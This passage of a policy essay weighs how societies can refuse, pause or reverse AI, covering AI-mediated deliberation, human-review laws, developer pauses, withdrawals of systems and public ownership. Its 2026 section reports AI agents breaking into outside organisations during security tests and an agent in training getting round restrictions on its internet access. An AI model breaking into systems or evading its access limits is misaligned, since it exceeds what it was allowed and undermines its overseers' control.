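Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that competition forces everyone to be reckless. Waymo, a cautious developer of self-driving cars, pulled ahead, while its more aggressive rival Cruise lost its licence and closed. Countries raced to build nuclear weapons but not nuclear power stations, partly because an accident at a power station mostly harms the country that built it. However, their analysis leaves out military AI, where refusing AI is probably most dangerous.

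People who see AI as a normal technology agree with much of the argument about power. They think that if AI is a normal technology, inequality, mass surveillance and concentrated power matter far more than the risk of AI escaping human control. They disagree with the argument about how much time people have and how much people can do in that time. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) says that AI does good or harm when people deploy it, which gives individuals, organisations and governments many chances to intervene. It calls the thesis as much a prescription as a prediction, so slow adoption is partly a choice it recommends to societies.

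Slow change can still be hard to reverse, as it was when factories switched to electric motors. In the interview *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, the political scientist Yascha Mounk objected that a change on the scale of electricity seems fairly abnormal even if it takes decades. Extra time helps only if people notice what they are losing and act before the alternatives are gone.

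The forecast of slow change is also in dispute. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argues that advanced AI will spread quickly once it exists. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted in 2025 that AI would not be much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. Hackenburg and colleagues' *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026) reported that AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. People often give to charity willingly, so this result doesn't refute the prediction, but it makes it look less likely to hold. Narayanan's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026) says the framework holds "unless and until" there is some break with the past, such as AI starting to improve itself.

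### Making new arrangements workable

AI can also widen a society's choices by making practical what used to take too much work. If 10,000 citizens each wrote 200 words about a new tax, one person reading at 250 words a minute would need about 133 hours to get through all 2 million words. No council could expect its members to do that, but an AI system could summarise the comments in minutes. Political scientists have long struggled to combine mass participation, equal influence and careful discussion, because improving two of these usually makes the third worse. Fast summaries and translation might ease that trade-off.

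The best-known test is the Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind system named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas and described in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler et al., 2024). Each member of a small group, usually about five people, writes an opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age. One language model drafts many group statements, and a second predicts how each member would rank them. The system combines the predicted rankings, as in an election, and shows the group the statements that do best. Members then criticise the winning statement, and the system uses their criticisms to write a new version.

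The study had 5,734 participants in Britain. They preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators about 56% of the time and rated them as clearer and less biased. Participants' opinions also tended to move closer together. Tessler and colleagues got similar results in an online citizens' assembly with a representative sample of the British public. Successful statements included dissenters' views as well as the majority's.

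A preference of 56 to 44 is modest, and the human mediators were participants chosen for the role, not professionals. The result still matters, because few towns could pay a skilled mediator for every group of five residents. But the machine only helps people express what they already think. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) points out that the machine doesn't inform participants about the issue, and that people still need to check that the process is fair.

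Later critics object more to the system's aim than to its performance. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises Volpe's argument that a machine built to maximise agreement may conflict with Habermas's own theory, which doesn't treat consensus as the goal of discussion. Palomo Hernández adds that designers make political choices when they decide what the system optimises and how it combines opinions. For example, tenants and landlords might all endorse a statement that housing should be affordable, but that statement leaves out rent control, which they disagree about.

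*Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) offers a partial answer. Common ground can mean points that people accept for the sake of discussion without deeply believing them, and an AI mediator's statement can also set out where they still disagree. Tenants and landlords, for example, could then vote on rent control with a better idea of what the dispute is about, so the mediation would prepare them to make the political decision instead of making it for them.

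The machine also doesn't save participants much time, since they must still read, write and come back for later rounds. *Habermolt* (2026) proposes giving each person an AI representative that deliberates for them. That would let busy people take part, but they would miss the chance to hear from others and change their minds. If the representatives all ran on the same model, they might agree for reasons unrelated to the people they represent.

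Governments have begun using related tools. In 2024 Taiwan's digital ministry brought 447 citizens together online in small groups to discuss fraudulent advertisements, and AI helped summarise what they said. Parliament passed a law against online fraud a few months later, although public anger might have led to one anyway. In early 2025, about 7,900 residents of the area around Bowling Green, Kentucky, proposed some 4,000 ideas for its future and cast more than a million votes on them. AI helped sort the ideas, and more than 2,300 had at least 80% support. The residents chose to take part, so they may not have been typical. Agreeing on an idea is also easier than agreeing on who should pay for it.

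### Limits on AI in 2026

In September 2026, California banned employers from letting AI alone decide to fire someone. Employers can still use AI under a ban like this, but it keeps a person in the process who can notice an unusual case and be held responsible for the decision.

A human reviewer may merely approve whatever the software recommends. A manager who has to review 200 recommended dismissals in an eight-hour day has less than two and a half minutes for each. European law already gives people some protection against fully automated decisions. In 2023 a Dutch appeal court ruled for several drivers whom Uber had dismissed for alleged fraud, finding that the company's human reviewers had played little more than a symbolic part. A rule requiring human review therefore needs to give the reviewer enough time, information and authority to reject a recommendation.

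Illinois has passed a law that relies on audits, which leave the AI in use but give outsiders a chance to find problems before everyone depends on it. New York City has required annual bias audits of some automated hiring tools since 2023, with discouraging results. Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers for *Null Compliance* (2024) and found that only 18 had published an audit. The law let employers decide whether their tools were covered, so nobody could tell how many of the other 373 were breaking it.

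In 2026, some AI developers limited their own work. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security test. OpenAI later paused some training for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra*. Anthropic's models had also broken into outside organisations during tests. The company said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had stopped external hacking tests and paused its riskier training for several weeks.

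OpenAI announced a wider pause in September, after an agent in training got round restrictions on its internet access. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, then reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised limits. These decisions are good evidence that a company can hold back during a race, but weaker evidence that it can do so for long, because most of the pauses lasted only weeks and an embarrassing security failure gave both companies a strong reason to stop.

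### Pausing a model and withdrawing one

Pausing training delays the developer's work and costs it money, but models already in use stay available. Withdrawing a system forces its users to change how they work. A hospital can carry on as it does today if the next model arrives six months late, but it may have to cancel appointments if it loses the current one. A pause can therefore keep options open, but it can't restore those people have already lost.

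Societies have withdrawn widely used systems before. By 2006, about 90% of Dutch voters cast their ballots on electronic machines. That October, a group of activists showed on television that they could tamper with the most common model. The government soon began withdrawing the machines, and the country went back to paper ballots.

Facebook made a similar choice in 2021, when it shut down the system that recognised faces in users' photos and said it would delete the face data of more than a billion people. More than a third of its daily users had turned the system on. But its parent company, Meta, could still build another, and by 2024 it was testing facial recognition again to detect fraudulent advertisements.

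England withdrew a grading algorithm in 2020 after four days. School exams had been cancelled because of the pandemic, so the regulator used a statistical model to adjust the grades teachers had predicted. The model lowered nearly 40% of them. After students protested, the government went back to the teachers' grades, which schools had already submitted.

These withdrawals were possible largely because the alternatives were still available. Anyone can mark a paper ballot, and the teachers had already done their work. Competition also mattered little, since no country falls behind its rivals by counting votes more slowly. A bank would find it much harder to remove AI from its fraud department if it had dismissed its investigators and its competitors had kept the software.

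### Agreements among rivals

AI is easier to refuse if rivals agree to refuse it together, since none of them then falls behind. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for companies to coordinate the pace of development and for governments to cooperate worldwide. He also proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, which Anthropic committed to doing and OpenAI promised to match. Later that month, six technology companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House on internal controls and outside auditors.

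A voluntary promise to pause AI training does little if companies can profit by breaking it. Suppose a company would gain $2 billion by secretly training a model during a pause and would lose $5 billion if anyone found out. Cheating would be profitable on average if the chance of getting caught were below 40%. Evaluators inside the company can raise that chance, but they can't inspect a foreign laboratory that refuses to admit them.

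The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), also by Kapoor and Narayanan, argues that restricting AI would be harder than restricting nuclear weapons. Nuclear controls took a treaty, an international inspectorate and decades of diplomacy, and they worked as well as they did partly because a bomb needs enriched uranium. Kapoor and Narayanan say that AI has no such bottleneck and that rivals can match the leading models within months. Their argument seems too strong for the largest training runs, which need huge numbers of chips from very few suppliers. It is more convincing for abilities that an open-weight model already has.

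Enforcing an agreement that strictly limits AI might also require a government to license models, ban open-weight ones and control what researchers publish, which would leave power with the companies that got licences. Kapoor and Narayanan recall that the US government once restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Courts and officials later removed most of the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking. Kapoor and Narayanan would rather spend money on defences that work no matter who has the AI, such as repairing hospital software or screening orders for synthetic DNA. These defences make rivals' AI less dangerous, but they do little for businesses that are losing customers to AI, such as translation agencies.

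### Human alternatives and expiry dates

Societies can give up AI more easily if people stay in practice at the work it does. The US Naval Academy dropped its training in navigation by the stars in 2006, then brought it back in 2015 because an enemy might disable satellite navigation. A hospital could do something similar by having doctors read a tenth of its scans without AI. For a hospital that handles 50,000 scans a year, that would be 5,000 scans. If reading them this way added $30 per scan, it would cost an extra $150,000 a year. Patients needn't get worse care, because the AI could check each of these scans after the doctor had recorded an opinion.

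But doctors who read a tenth of the scans couldn't take over the rest if the AI suddenly failed. They can keep the skill and teach it to others, so that doctors could gradually go back to reading every scan. The arrangement may also seem to achieve nothing for years, which makes it easy to cut from a budget. A law or a condition of the hospital's insurance could protect it.

A public system with an expiry date stops unless its supporters win a vote to keep it, whereas public systems usually keep running until someone wins the fight to remove them. The US Congress has attached expiry dates to surveillance powers. In March 2020 it let one of these powers lapse, which had allowed the government to demand business records in security investigations. But it renewed a larger programme, which collects the communications of foreigners abroad, in 2012, 2018 and 2024.

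Reviews take time, and a supplier that may lose its contract in five years will probably charge more. The greater weakness is that a legislature can't credibly threaten to switch off a system if nobody remembers how to pay benefits without it. An expiry date therefore requires a working alternative, which the agency should have to test before each vote. Rules about AI could also have expiry dates, since a badly drafted rule can be as hard to remove as bad software. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that regulation can freeze today's business models and product categories too early.

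### Switching suppliers and public computing

A right to switch supplier mainly limits the power of companies that already have customers. Since September 2025, the EU's Data Act has let customers of cloud computing services leave with no more than two months' notice and has required suppliers to help them move. From January 2027, suppliers may not charge for the switch. In the earlier example, a switching cost of $30,000 let the supplier charge almost $130,000. If the law cut that cost to $5,000, the supplier could charge just under $105,000.

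If customers have a legal right to switch AI suppliers, suppliers have to build tools for moving data, and they may offer smaller discounts because customers can leave early. Switching can also remain difficult after the data has been moved. An office that has spent two years writing instructions for one model may find that they work badly with another, and its staff will have to learn what mistakes the new model tends to make. A right to switch also doesn't reduce dependence on AI in general.

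Public computing gives researchers and public bodies an alternative to renting from large companies. In September 2025, two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, an open-weight model trained on a public supercomputer. They also published their training methods and data sources, so others can study the model or build on it. A town could run such a model even if every commercial developer changed its terms.

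Britain spent £225 million on Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer in Bristol that opened fully in 2025. That is a lot for a research budget, but only about 0.04% of what the four largest technology companies planned to invest in 2026. Public machines on this scale can't produce models that keep up with the best commercial ones, and the Swiss and British machines both use Nvidia's chips. They are more useful for work in which permanent access to an adequate model matters more than top performance. Public ownership also gives the government the power to decide who gets computing time, so an independent body should make those decisions.

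### Owning a share of AI

Wider ownership of companies could counter AI's shift of power toward a few groups. In *Moore's Law for Everything* (2021), Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, proposed an annual tax on large American companies of 2.5% of their market value, payable in shares. A national fund would distribute the proceeds to all adult citizens. If the companies paid entirely in shares and nobody sold any, citizens would own about 22% of each company after ten years.

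Existing shareholders would bear most of the cost, and some companies might move abroad to avoid it. The payments could also be small at first. If a fund owned a tenth of AI companies together worth $10 trillion and received 4% of its holding in dividends each year, it would collect $40 billion, or less than $120 for each person in the United States. People could live on the payments only if profits grew much larger, so the fund would have to secure its share before anyone knew whether that would happen.

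Governments can also take the money back. Alaska has paid residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982. In 2016 the governor cut it by about half during a budget crisis, and the state's supreme court ruled the next year that the legislature didn't have to pay the full amount. Alaskans could at least vote against politicians who cut the dividend, and many did. Shares that people own themselves would be harder to take than a yearly payment, but poor people would be most likely to sell them.

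Wide ownership could also make it harder for society to change course. People whose income depends on AI profits have a reason to oppose any rule that would reduce those profits, just as homeowners often oppose new housing that might lower their homes' value. Jedlička expects AI companies' workers and suppliers to form a political bloc in defence of AI, and a national fund could add every citizen to it. Investing the fund's money across the whole economy would give people less reason to protect AI companies, but it would also give them a smaller share of the gains if those companies far outperformed the rest.
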